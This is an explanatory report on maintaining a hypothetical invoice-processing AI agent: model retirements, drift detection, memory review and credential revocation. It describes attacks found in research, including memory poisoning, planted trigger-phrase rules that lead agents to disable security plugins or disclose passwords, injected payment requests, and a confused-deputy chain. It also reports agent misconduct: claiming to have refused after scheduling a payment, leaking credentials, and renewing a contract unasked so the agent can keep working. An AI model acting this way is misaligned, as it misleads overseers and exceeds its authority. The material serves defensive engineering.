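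These data give little support to the common reassurances that a layer for switching between suppliers, or experience of earlier retirements, helps projects migrate on time. Code that already used such a layer needed a smaller repair than most agents did, but 70% of those migrations were still late. In the 85 projects that had been through two or more retirements, 73% of migrations were late the first time and 73% afterwards. The data come from public code, so companies with paid maintenance staff may do better. However, the search could not find projects that never replaced a retired model, so the figures may understate the problem.

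### Names that lead to a different model

When OpenAI or Anthropic retires a model, requests for it fail. Google sometimes redirects those requests to another model. On 8 October 2026 Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it had released eight weeks earlier, and routed requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notices, records that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have also gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December. Google had given four weeks' notice of that change and warned that the newer model calls tools differently.

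Redirection keeps an agent running, but with a model that its owner never approved. The invoice agent's nightly comparison reads the model's name from the agent's settings, so it would not detect the change. The comparison should also record any model name that the supplier returns with each response, and somebody should check the supplier's change log. Names such as `gemini-flash-latest` are unsuitable for a baseline because Google routinely moves them to newer models, as it did in January and May 2026.

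### Detecting change from the model's probabilities

Suppliers can alter a model without announcing it, for example by compressing it to save money or by replacing the software that runs it. Faults can have the same effect. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic on three faults in 2025, in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The paper also cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that was directly runnable fell from 52% to 10% within three months in 2023. This fall is poor evidence of unannounced change, because the study compared two versions that OpenAI had labelled as different.

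One unusual answer proves little, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. A test for change therefore compares a set of earlier responses, the baseline, with a set of new ones, and calculates whether they differ by more than chance would explain. The cheapest such test uses the model's probabilities. Before a model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and some suppliers return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record these values. The test has four steps:

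1. Collect the same number of responses for the baseline and for the current model.
2. Average each token's log-probability within each set, and let S be the average absolute difference between the two sets.
3. Mix all the responses, split them at random into two equal groups and calculate S again. Repeat this many times.
4. Count how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

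Suppose the supplier returns values for two tokens:

```text
                    Token A    Token B
Baseline average     -0.70      -1.60
Current average      -0.95      -1.30
Difference            0.25       0.30     S = (0.25 + 0.30)/2 = 0.275
```

If only 4 of 1,000 random splits give 0.275 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

The threshold needs to be stricter when the test runs often. If the company treated every p-value below 0.05 as a change, hourly tests would raise about 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false alarms a day on an unchanged model. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored real services, they compared each day's 24 hourly samples with the previous day's. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

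To measure sensitivity, they made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models and compared ten responses from each version with ten from the original. The method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning on a single conversation. Across all alterations, a changed model gave a higher S than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for an approach based on repeated algebra questions. Hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year per model at GPT-4.1 prices, against $332 for the algebra questions. The method was much worse at detecting LoRA fine-tuning, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights and so changes the model less.

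Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes among 189 model services from ten providers. None were on OpenAI's 19 services, and 34 affected models with public weights, which users might have expected to be the most stable. No provider confirmed a change, so some of the 37 may be false alarms.

Only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers' models, returned log-probabilities. Comparing each day's responses with the previous day's could also miss a change that the supplier introduces in small steps over several weeks. To check whether the model still matches the approved one, the owner should also compare later responses with ones stored on the day of approval.

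### Detecting change from the answers

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which needs only the text of a model's answers. It sends each prompt in a fixed set several times, for a total of 800 short requests. A separate program turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar texts get vectors that are close together. These vectors together form the fingerprint.

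For each prompt, the system compares the baseline answers X with the current answers Y by their energy distance:

```text
2 × average distance between X and Y
  − average distance within X
  − average distance within Y
```

If the two sets come from the same model under the same conditions, the result should be close to zero. Stability Monitor adds up the distances for all prompts and calculates a p-value by random re-splitting, as in the log-probability test. It then accumulates the evidence from successive fingerprints and reports a change once the total passes a preset limit. Several slightly unusual fingerprints in a row can therefore raise an alarm even if none of them would alone. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

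| | Log-probability tracking | Stability Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | One, with one token in reply, every hour | 800 short ones per fingerprint, every few hours |
| Baseline | The previous 24 hourly responses | The first fingerprint, until an alarm replaces it |
| Smallest change detected in tests | One step of fine-tuning | A temperature of 0.6 instead of 0.7 |
| Speed | Not measured on known changes to live services | At the next fingerprint, except 18 fingerprints for the temperature change |
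| Works with | Services that return log-probabilities | Any service that returns text |

Temperature controls how much the model's answers vary. Leshin and colleagues also changed the model family, the version, the software that ran the model and its degree of compression, and Stability Monitor detected each change at the next fingerprint. In live use, the monitor flagged nearly every fingerprint of the open model Kimi K2 at the host DeepInfra in November 2025, but none at Moonshot, the model's developer. At another host, Parasail, staff confirmed that the flagged change came from switching hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

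Neither method shows whether a change matters for invoices. After an alarm, somebody should run the agent's own test tasks and restrict the agent if the results are worse. Stability Monitor resets its baseline automatically after an alarm, which is convenient for tracking a supplier but wrong for an approved agent. The company should keep the fingerprint taken on the day of approval as the baseline until Marsh accepts the changed model.

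### Equal averages can hide different failures

Suppliers often recommend a successor that scores higher on benchmarks than the old model. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested how much an average score conceals. They asked three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 900 public test questions, repeating each question 50 times per model and changing only the model name in the requests. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. When they shuffled the model labels 1,000 times, this rule produced almost no false findings.

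All nine comparisons contained both reliable gains and reliable losses. These three had small changes in the average:

| Upgrade and type of question | Change in average | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol, following instructions | −2.0 points | 10.7% | 13.3% |

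Running each question once would have been a poor substitute for running it 50 times. Xu and Wu drew one of the 50 runs at random for each question and model. These single runs went from right to wrong in only 87 of the 202 cases that had become reliably worse, and in 88 cases that had not. An engineer relying on single runs would have missed more than half of the real losses, and half of the apparent losses would have been unproven.

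The measured change between models also depends on the scoring rule. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points when the scorer ignored small differences in format. A person reading the answers would hardly notice these differences, but they can stop an agent whose output goes straight into another program.

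Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. An agent doing work that both models almost always get right should show fewer changes.

### An example with 200 invoices

Suppose Marsh's company has 200 old invoices with known correct outcomes and runs each one ten times with the current model and ten times with the proposed replacement.

| Type of task | Tasks | Present model, correct runs | Successor, correct runs |
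|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoices | 176 | 1,760 of 1,760 | 1,760 of 1,760 |
| Blurred scans | 12 | 24 of 120 | 108 of 120 |
| Credit notes | 12 | 108 of 120 | 24 of 120 |
| All tasks | 200 | 1,892 of 2,000 | 1,892 of 2,000 |

Both models score 94.6%, but their errors have different consequences. When the current model misreads a blurred scan, the amount doesn't match the purchase order and the case goes to a clerk. The successor usually treats a credit note, which records money the supplier owes the company, as an invoice and schedules a payment to that supplier.

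If the present model handles a single credit note correctly in nine runs out of ten and the successor in two, Fisher's exact test, which Xu and Wu also used, gives a p-value of 0.0055. With 200 tasks, some small p-values will occur by chance, so the cutoff has to be stricter than 0.05. Under their correction, if 24 tasks show a difference this large, the cutoff is 24/200 × 0.05 = 0.006, and all 24 differences are narrowly significant. If only the 12 credit notes had changed, the cutoff would have been 0.003, and none would have been individually significant.

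The company can run more repeats or compare whole types of task. For credit notes as a group, the number of correct runs fell from 108 to 24, an unmistakable drop. Chishti and colleagues recommend grouping tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause and setting a separate pass mark for each group. The company has to choose the groups before seeing the results, because almost any two models will differ on some group chosen afterwards.

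### Safety after an upgrade or fine-tuning

The evidence on safety is limited. Kim counted code changes, and Xu and Wu measured correct answers. Their 135,000 responses include only ten refusals, too few to tell whether an upgrade makes a model more likely to carry out harmful requests.

Chishti and colleagues come closest to measuring security, in a trial of seven Claude models on 25 programming prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the next day its output failed a test for safe encoding, under the same model name. The researchers suspect an unannounced change to the service. Chance could also explain the result, because they ran each prompt only three to five times through a chat website, and the same prompt sometimes produced code that passed in one run and failed in another.

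The mechanism is known at least for fine-tuning, where training a model on one subject can change its answers on others, as Chauvin and colleagues note. They cite a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when nobody intends it. The earlier finding that agents become less safe when they retrain their own models is consistent with this. These findings don't show how often a commercial upgrade weakens an agent's safeguards, so each owner has to test its own agent.

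A more capable successor may also use permissions that the old model never used. If the present model has never called the tool that cancels transfers, its tests contain no evidence of how a successor would use that tool. Marsh should compare which tools each model calls and, before the new model starts, remove any permission the work doesn't need.

### Replacing the invoice agent's model

Suppose the supplier gives 60 days' notice. The company could divide the time like this:

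| Days after notice | Work | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Shortlist successors and try the agent's real settings | The model accepts the settings and returns the required format |
| 6–15 | Run the 200 tasks ten times on each model | No type of task is worse, or the engineer has a fix |
| 16–20 | Test refusals and tool permissions | No forbidden tool call |
| 21–34 | Run both models on live invoices, with only the old one acting | Somebody has explained every difference in payments |
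| 35–48 | Give the new model 5% of invoices, then 25%, then all | Clerks find no wrong payment |
| 49–60 | Keep the old model ready | None: the old model stops on day 60 |

**A company should build its test set before the provider announces a model's shutdown.** The test set should come from real work and include rare cases such as credit notes. Once engineers have set the correct outcomes, they shouldn't change them to suit a new model. The company should also save the old model's results, because nobody can produce them after the shutdown. It should keep the test set and the results on its own systems, because a provider's testing platform can shut down too. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, OpenAI's hosted platform for such tests was due to shut down on 30 November 2026.

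The first trial of a successor often reveals simple incompatibilities. For example, Anthropic's newest interface version rejects any request that sets a temperature. Format problems are also common enough to check for early. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers about 5.3 million customer-service questions a month. The team dropped two candidates that could not reliably produce the required format, and fixed the format problem in a third by adding examples to its instructions.

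Engineers should first compare the models with unchanged instructions, to see which differences come from the model. Rewriting the instructions may not be worth much effort. Casey and colleagues tried manual and automatic rewrites for one successor model, and none was clearly better than the original on both test sets. If an engineer does add an instruction about credit notes, they have to run the whole set again, as with the tax-field skill.

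**Scoring can distort the comparison.** Casey and colleagues used a language model to judge answers and checked it against human judgements. On Verint's own test set, their best automatic judge accepted about 90% of correct answers, but also about 38% of wrong ones. With such a judge, a ten-point fall in real accuracy appears as a fall of only about five points:

```text
10 × (0.905 − 0.375) = 5.3
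```

They corrected for these errors and for the small samples before choosing a model. The invoice agent's results are easier to score because a program can compare the supplier, amount and payment date with the known answer.

**Refusals should be counted separately from errors.** Verint's system can answer "I don't know", which is better than a confident error but useless if it happens too often. One automatic rewrite of the system's instructions reduced errors on Verint's own questions partly by raising the share of these answers from 2.1% to 7.5%. The invoice agent's equivalent is passing a case to a clerk. A replacement model that passes on twice as many cases may look more accurate but leave the clerks with much more work.

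The permission tests use tasks that the agent must not complete, such as paying an invoice for €6,000, paying an unregistered supplier, or changing bank details because hidden text in an invoice says to. They should run against a copy of the payment system, and the engineer should check the model's tool calls as well as its final message, because a model can write that it has refused after scheduling the payment. Twenty passes in a row don't rule out a substantial failure rate, since a model that fails 14% of the time would still pass all twenty about once in twenty attempts. The accounting system and the bank should therefore enforce the payment limit and the supplier register themselves, whichever model is running.

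During the parallel run, both models receive the same live invoices. The software carries out the old model's actions and only records what the new one would have done. The new model needs a separate copy of the memory store, or its notes would influence the old model's work. OpenAI recommends comparing response times and costs as well as outputs before the switch. Verint ruled out one of its more accurate candidates because of response time alone. The candidate's median was 1.73 seconds on one test set, compared with 1.19 for the old model.

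During the staged switch, the software should assign each invoice to only one model, so that no payment depends on both. Marsh signs a new baseline with the successor's exact version before the first 5% of invoices move to it, whether or not the company also requires a full renewed approval. The company also has to set new normal ranges for monitoring. If a clerk finds a wrong payment on day 40, the company can return to the old model the same afternoon. From day 60 it can no longer switch back, so the clerks would have to process the affected invoices by hand until somebody corrects the fault.

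## Reviewing, correcting and expiring what an agent remembers

When the invoice agent moves to its new model, it keeps the memory store that the old model filled. Marsh's baseline holds only a hash of that store from 16 March, which stopped matching as soon as the agent saved its next note. The store's hash changes every working day, and she can't tell from it which changes matter, so somebody has to review the individual entries.

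### One entry from writing to deletion

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) follows a memory through writing, storage, retrieval, use in an action, sharing and deletion. A memory can go wrong at any of these points. Suppose a supplier, Nordholm Packaging, emails new bank details in May. A clerk phones Nordholm, confirms the change and tells the agent that the emailed details are fine. The agent records this.

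| Date | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Writing | The agent saves "Nordholm can change its bank details by email" |
| 30 June | Consolidation | The memory software merges several notes into "Suppliers can change bank details by email" |
| 20 August | Retrieval | A forged email with new details for a different supplier brings up the June summary |
| 20 August | Sharing | Another department's assistant, which reads the same store and may use `update_supplier`, changes the register |
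| 24 August | Deletion | A clerk deletes the May note, but the June summary remains |

The agent's first mistake was to leave out the phone call, the only reason the change was safe. Notes often omit this kind of qualification. In PASB, a test Lin and colleagues describe, a user made a claim in one session, and the agent sometimes recorded it more confidently than the user had stated it. When researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

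Consolidation then turned one supplier's exception into a general rule. It also hid the rule's source, so a reader of the June summary can't tell whether it rests on a clerk's decision or a stranger's email. Retrieval made things worse by matching on wording. The summary closely resembled the August email, but similar wording doesn't establish that an entry applies to the case or is still in force. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that an agent can keep following a policy that someone has replaced, and can also keep refusing something that is permitted again.

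Marsh had blocked `update_supplier` for the invoice agent, so the entry could do limited damage there. But when the store was shared, the entry also reached an assistant that could act on it. In MemLeak, another experiment in the survey, agents with a pooled store disclosed one user's entries to other users. Separate stores, an ownership filter, and an ownership check on the retrieved text each stopped the leak. Switching memory off may not be enough, because some agents in another experiment passed goals to later agents through shared files.

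The clerk's deletion failed because an entry's contents can also remain in summaries, search indexes, logs and unfinished plans. Failing to find the original entry in a search is therefore weak evidence that the agent has forgotten what it said.

### Planted entries

An attacker could have produced the same sentence by adding it to an invoice. The attacks in the survey need little access. MINJA plants false records by asking the agent ordinary questions, and eTAMP needs only a web page that the agent visits while working. AgentPoison, which assumes that the attacker can write to the stored collection, succeeded in at least 80% of attempts with less than 0.1% of the entries poisoned.

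Such rates depend heavily on what the researchers count. InjecMEM succeeded 76.6% of the time when the agent retrieved the planted entry, but in 35.6% of all attempts. These figures imply the agent retrieved the entry in a little under half of the attempts.

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes 104 tasks in which the agent's memory already contains a harmful rule. The rule ties an innocent phrase, such as "according to my standard performance testing procedure", to a harmful action. The action might be disabling a security plugin or disclosing a password. The user then makes an ordinary request containing the phrase. Averaged over twelve models, 42% of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 9% of tasks in which the instructions were hidden in web pages, emails and other outside content. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that agents are much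 more likely to follow harmful instructions from their own memory than from outside text.

The same benchmark includes 77 attacks that span several sessions. An early step plants a memory or a harmful skill, and a later request triggers it.

| Model | Attacks that ended in harm | Attacks the agent recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 57% |
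| GLM-5 | 44% | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 49% | 47% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 51% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61% | 17% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 68% | 22% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 74% | 4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 also judged every result and led GPT-5.4 by only two attacks out of 77, so its first place should be treated with some caution. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for biased judging to explain, and even the best models failed about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but an owner shouldn't rely on the model to reject a bad memory.

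### Ordinary entries that become unsafe elsewhere

The clerk in the Nordholm case was honest, and so was the agent's note. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, call this kind of failure temporal memory contamination: harmless entries pile up, and a later request retrieves one that is unsafe in its new setting. They describe three common forms in office assistants:

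- An agent passes information from one context to another, for example by telling an outside creditor a transaction count from an internal message.
- It prefers an old fact to a correction, as when it used a stored postcode although the current email gave a new one.
- It combines entries into a claim that none of them supports. One agent had summarised two severance payments as a range of £15,000 to £25,000, then promised a third employee £20,000.

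It is hard to show that memory causes such failures, because an agent's work also changes over time. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran agents on the mailbox of one employee of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The mailbox held 1,867 emails from January 2000 to August 2001. Unsafe replies accumulated both for an agent with memory and for one without. As Enron approached collapse, the volume of email surged and the subjects became more sensitive, which made later messages harder to answer safely. Monthly incident counts alone therefore could not show how many of the failures were due to memory.

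Their main experiment removes this problem by keeping the test requests the same while the memory grows:

1. Reset the agent and replay the first 200 messages, so that it builds up its memory.
2. Freeze a copy of the memory, so that the test can't add to it.
3. Give the agent 40 fixed, harmless requests, once with the frozen memory and once with none.
4. Repeat with the first 400 messages, then 600, and so on.

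A violation counts as memory-induced only if the reply is unsafe with memory but safe without it, and the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved. A rate of 0.3 therefore means memory made 12 of the 40 replies unsafe.

The researchers compared eight memory designs on the Enron mail and on two invented offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 messages each. Full Memory keeps everything, Short-Term Memory favours recent exchanges, and Long-Term Memory searches the whole history by meaning. Generative Agents adds the model's reflections to its entries, MemoryBank forgets gradually, and MemGPT separates what to keep at hand from what to archive. MemTree arranges entries in a tree, and Self-Controlled Memory combines broad search with summaries.

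With the requests held fixed, the rate usually rose as the memory grew. Long-Term Memory, Generative Agents, MemTree and Self-Controlled Memory showed the larger increases and reached about 0.3 to 0.5 in the invented offices. The rate for Short-Term Memory stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates on the Enron mail were lower, around 0.05 to 0.15. The rise was steeper for systems that searched far back into the history and for those that retrieved summaries rather than original text. When the researchers shuffled the messages before replaying them, the rate still rose with memory size, though the trend weakened considerably for MemTree, so the content of the memory matters more than the order in which it arrived.

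These rates are too high to use as forecasts. The 40 requests came from a pool on which at least one design had already failed, although a random sample showed the same trend at a lower level. The language model that judged the replies also labelled too many as memory-induced. When people checked 855 pairs of replies, they agreed with 81 of the model's 161 memory-induced labels and found no cases it had missed. For the registrar, only 29% of the labels were right. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise the rate equally at every memory size and so can't create a trend. That may not be true of every error. One common error was to treat a person's own record, returned to that person, as a leak, which can happen only once the record is in memory.

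A second experiment measured violations without using a judge. The researchers gave agents on two platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, 20 programming tasks and put unique fake credentials in their files. They counted a violation if a credential appeared in a reply, a written file or the log of tool calls. In each task the agent followed a workflow note it had saved earlier, while the researchers increased the amount of unrelated, harmless memory around the note from nothing to 20,000 tokens. Violations increased in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's violations rose to 2 of 20 tasks on OpenClaw and 6 of 20 on SecLaw, and no agent ever flagged the problem. With only 20 tasks the individual rates are rough, but the increase across all seven combinations is stronger evidence. The researchers suggest that a large memory dilutes safety instructions and makes handling credentials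 look routine. Whatever the cause, the amount of memory alone appears to be a risk, which is a reason to delete harmless entries as well as bad ones.

### AgingBench and the loss of facts

Memory can also fail by losing information the agent needs. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) presents AgingBench, which tests ten memory systems on simulated histories of 50 to 200 sessions and distinguishes four kinds of ageing.

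| Kind | What happens | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Rewriting drops a detail | A summary loses one supplier's discount |
| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one | The agent uses the terms of a supplier with a similar name |
| Revision | The agent answers with an old value | It applies last year's payment period |
| Maintenance | Work on the agent removes knowledge | A new model rewrites the notes and omits some |

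The benchmark introduces one event, the replacement of the model that maintains the memory. At session 30 of 50, a second model takes over all writing to the memory, while the model that reads the memory and answers stays the same. The control is an identical run without the replacement. Some of the tested systems routinely compact their memory, rewriting it to fit a word limit, so the benchmark doesn't introduce compaction as a separate event. Deliberate flushes of the memory and moves to new storage are left for future work.

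To find out why an answer was wrong, Zhu and colleagues ask the same question under three conditions. First the system runs as deployed. Then a perfect search hands the model every relevant entry that the system stored. Finally the model receives the relevant passages of the original conversation. The differences in accuracy point to the faulty step:

```text
Retrieval error = perfect search − as deployed
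Writing error   = original text − perfect search
Use error       = 100% − original text

Example: 60% as deployed, 90% with perfect search, 98% with original text
Retrieval 30 points, writing 8 points, use 2 points
```

In one case, a user's budget app worked with one bank and a friend's app with another. Six of seven memory systems wrongly named the friend's bank as the user's. Perfect search corrected three of them. The other three had never properly stored which bank went with which app, or had since lost that information, and only giving them the original text helped. An engineer who saw only the six identical answers might have tried to fix all six systems with better search, which could have helped only three.

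No system was best on all four kinds of ageing. With GPT-6 Luna, MemoryOS lost no facts but gave an outdated value for 85% of the facts that had changed. A memory that the software summarised after every session gave outdated values for only 13%, but lost 56% of the facts that never changed. A notebook that the model itself edited did well on both measures with GPT-6 Luna (6% and 9%) and badly with the older GPT-4o mini (50% and 76%).

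The replacement results are relevant to the invoice agent's change of model. When a new model took over the writing, systems that store entries and search them barely changed, but some systems that keep rewriting one text lost a great deal of information. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a summary that Haiku 4.5 had maintained, the share of early facts still in memory at the end was 64 percentage points lower than in the control. Haiku 5.5 is the newer model, so an upgrade can damage a memory that the old model maintained well. The company should freeze the invoice agent's store during the switch, then compare the entries before and after the new model's first rewrites.

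Two cases suggest further alarms. In one, a summary kept a fact for 30 sessions, but the line containing it moved towards the end as the summary grew, and the fact disappeared when the software cut the summary to its word limit. In the other, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. Software can easily hold back any update that removes more than, say, a tenth of the store.

Memory tests should give the agent real work rather than quiz it on facts. Accuracy was lower when Zhu and colleagues asked for a task that depended on a fact, such as an email to "my current nutritionist", than when they asked for the fact itself. Most of the failed replies still looked complete. The benchmark uses synthetic histories, so it is better for comparing designs than for predicting how quickly a live agent will decline.

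### Agents that learn from their own work

Some agents store lessons and procedures, then use them to produce new ones. *Your Agent May Misevolve* and the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, both described earlier, make a good case that such an agent can degrade even when no one attacks it. But an owner can't tell from a lower safety score which lesson to remove.

A study in the survey by Lin and colleagues shows why it is difficult to correct what an agent has learned. Agents built new skills from earlier ones over several rounds, and some of the early skills were harmful. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all the skills built from them recovered more, though not all. In practice, nobody can trace those later skills unless the software recorded their origins when they were created. For an agent that handles payments, the cautious choice is to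 let it store facts but not procedures, although it will then repeat some work it could have learned to shorten.

### A maintenance procedure and its costs

Each step below removes some useful memory along with the dangerous kind, so the company needs to measure how much memory helps the agent. Lin and colleagues propose setting a minimum score on real tasks in advance and requiring the agent to reach it with the controls in place. The minimum must be higher than the agent's score without memory. If the invoice agent handles 91% of test invoices correctly without memory and 92% with tightly controlled memory, Marsh might reasonably switch memory off.

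**Record the source of each entry.** The record should travel with the entry through every summary. For the clerk's decision in May, it could look like this:

```text
text:          On 12 May a clerk confirmed Nordholm's new account by phone
kind:          fact
source:        clerk's reply to case 4471
derived from:  none
readable by:   invoice agent
expires:       12 August 2026
status:        active
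```

Checking an entry's text isn't enough, so its source matters too. Lin and colleagues report an experiment in which plain false statements passed the content filters. Accuracy recovered when entries from weak sources were ranked lower, but this could also push out true information from those sources. For the invoice agent, that might be a supplier's correct notice of a holiday closure. Several of the survey's researchers also built MemOS, a memory system that keeps detailed version records, which may partly explain the survey's preference for them.

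**Facts and instructions should be stored separately.** "Nordholm sends invoices in Danish" is a fact. "Nordholm can change its bank details by email" changes what the agent will accept, so it belongs in the instructions that Marsh signs, even though it is worded like a fact. To tell the two apart, a reviewer can ask whether deleting an entry would change what the agent is allowed to do. The drawback is that clerks can no longer teach the agent an exception by mentioning it, because somebody has to write the exception down and get it approved.

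The company should also restrict who can write to the agent's memory. An outsider would plant an entry through the text of invoices, emails and attachments, so the agent may propose notes from these but a clerk has to accept them. Notes from the clerks' own corrections can go in directly if they contain only facts. Reviewing notes takes clerks' time, and useful observations will wait in a queue or never get in. The queue has to stay short because a tired clerk may accept everything.

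**Expiry dates should run from the last confirmation.** Some memory systems keep the entries that the agent uses most often or most recently. Lin and colleagues point out that this rule can preserve an entry planted by an attacker, who designs it to come up often, and discard a genuine one. The invoice agent could keep anything about payments for 90 days and harmless preferences for a year. Expiry limits stale facts and the size of the memory. It also deletes facts that are still true but rarely needed, such as the discount of a supplier who invoices once a year, so the agent will have to ask about these again.

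**The company could test frozen copies of the memory every month**, using the method of Al-Tawaha and colleagues. It would run 40 fixed requests on a read-only copy, with and without memory, and compare the result with the previous month's. The set should mix ordinary invoices with requests that memory could cause the agent to mishandle, such as a message from one supplier that mentions another's prices. Testing takes computing time and an engineer's attention but removes nothing from the memory. The live agent would still need general behavioural alarms, since 40 requests can't cover all its work.

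A suspicious entry should go into quarantine, where the agent can't retrieve it but an investigator still can. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that could trigger this automatically by examining the request and the retrieved entries before the agent replies. The monitor caught 97% of memory-induced violations in the medical office and 98% at the registrar, but its combined scores imply that only about 54% and 40% of its alarms, respectively, were correct. At that rate, the company would withhold roughly one or more harmless entries for every bad one, and the affected cases would go to the clerks.

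**Deletion has to include everything derived from the entry.** This can be the most expensive step. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that makes every recorded descendant of a deleted source unreadable. When its creators deleted 1% of the messages in ten long conversations, the damage depended on how much text each summary had covered:

| Each summary covered | Derived memories lost | Answer quality before and after (F1) |
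|---|---|---|
| A whole session | 73.0% | 27.8 to 13.8 |
| Four messages | 3.8% | 31.8 to 30.7 |

The company can rebuild the lost summaries from the remaining messages, but the agent works with a poorer memory until it does. It is therefore worth keeping summaries short and basing each on few sources from the start.

After deleting an entry from an agent's memory, an engineer should try to recover the content with direct questions, paraphrases and ordinary tasks. If the agent still revealed it in 5% of such attempts, the chance of 59 attempts in a row failing to recover it would be less than 5%. This calculation applies only to the kinds of question the engineer thought of. It also helps to run the same tests on a control agent that never received the entry, because a model can sometimes guess the right answer.

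### Correcting the bank-details entry

On 24 August a clerk compares a planned payment with the supplier's approved account and finds that the account numbers don't match. Marsh stops the payment and suspends the other assistant's access to the invoice agent's memory. An administrator restores the correct account in the register. The IT department then searches the memory store for anything about bank details and quarantines both the May note and the June summary.

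Next, the company has to find out where the entry came from. The record leads to the clerk's reply in May, and the clerk remembers the phone call. If it had led to text in an invoice, the company would have to treat the entry as planted and look for others from the same sender. It would also have to treat the entry as planted if the source were missing, because the entry would read the same whether it was genuine or planted.

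The engineer deletes the note and the summary, rebuilds the summary from the remaining notes, and checks the second assistant's own memory for copies. Anyone who later restores an earlier state of the agent must apply these deletions again. The company also reviews every change to the register since 30 June, when the general rule first appeared.

Marsh bars bank details from the memory store altogether rather than replacing the entry, because the register already holds the current account details. She adds a rule to the agent's instructions that emailed bank details always go to a clerk, who phones the supplier on the number already in the register. The accounting system enforces the same rule by requiring a second person's approval for any new account number, whatever either assistant remembers. Each genuine change takes the clerks a few extra minutes.

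Finally, the engineer adds the forged August email to the monthly test, under the names of three different suppliers. The agent runs the test once with its memory and once without, and passes if both times it forwards all three emails to a clerk without recommending the change.

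## Renewing and revoking identities and credentials

When Marsh suspended the other department's assistant in August, the invoice agent could keep working because the two had separate accounts. If they had shared a login, she would have had to stop both. How quickly and precisely an organisation can withdraw an agent's access depends largely on how it set up the accounts.

### Identity, credential, permission and person

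People often use the word "access" for four things that begin and end at different times.

| | In the invoice agent | When it should end |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Its account in the company directory | When the company retires the agent, though the record stays |
| Credential | A token that opens the mailbox for an hour | When it expires or someone revokes it |
| Permission | Reading the invoice mailbox | When the agent's purpose no longer requires it |
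| Person it acts for | The clerk who sends a case back to the agent | When that task is finished |

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends a separate token for each task, tied to the running agent and to the person or system that started the task. The agent exchanges this token for narrower, short-lived credentials, each meant for one resource. A payment in the log can then be traced to the agent, the task and the person who started it.

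An agent can have a valid credential and sufficient permissions for an action it isn't authorised to take. In an example from the same guide, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor and amount may be within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task.

### When agents pass authority on

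The person behind a task is easily lost when one agent hands work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* traces a case close to Marsh's:

1. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. One message contains text that requests a payment.
3. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent but leaves out that the task was read-only.
4. The sub-agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential.
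5. The payment service recognises the caller and pays.

Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it for someone who has none. A check at login would not have helped, because every login in the chain was genuine. The usual remedy is to narrow authority at each step, so that the sub-agent receives a read-only credential. Some token designs let an agent add restrictions before passing a token on, such as a time limit or a single permitted recipient. Most versions made for agents are early proposals, and they work only if the receiving service can interpret the restrictions.

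The review suggests matching the checks to the risk. An agent can use narrow tokens for low-risk reading, the receiving service should check medium-risk operations, and a person should approve payments, deletions and changes of permission. By that standard, the invoice agent has too much freedom because it schedules small payments without a person's approval. This is another reason for the bank and the accounting system to enforce the agent's limits themselves.

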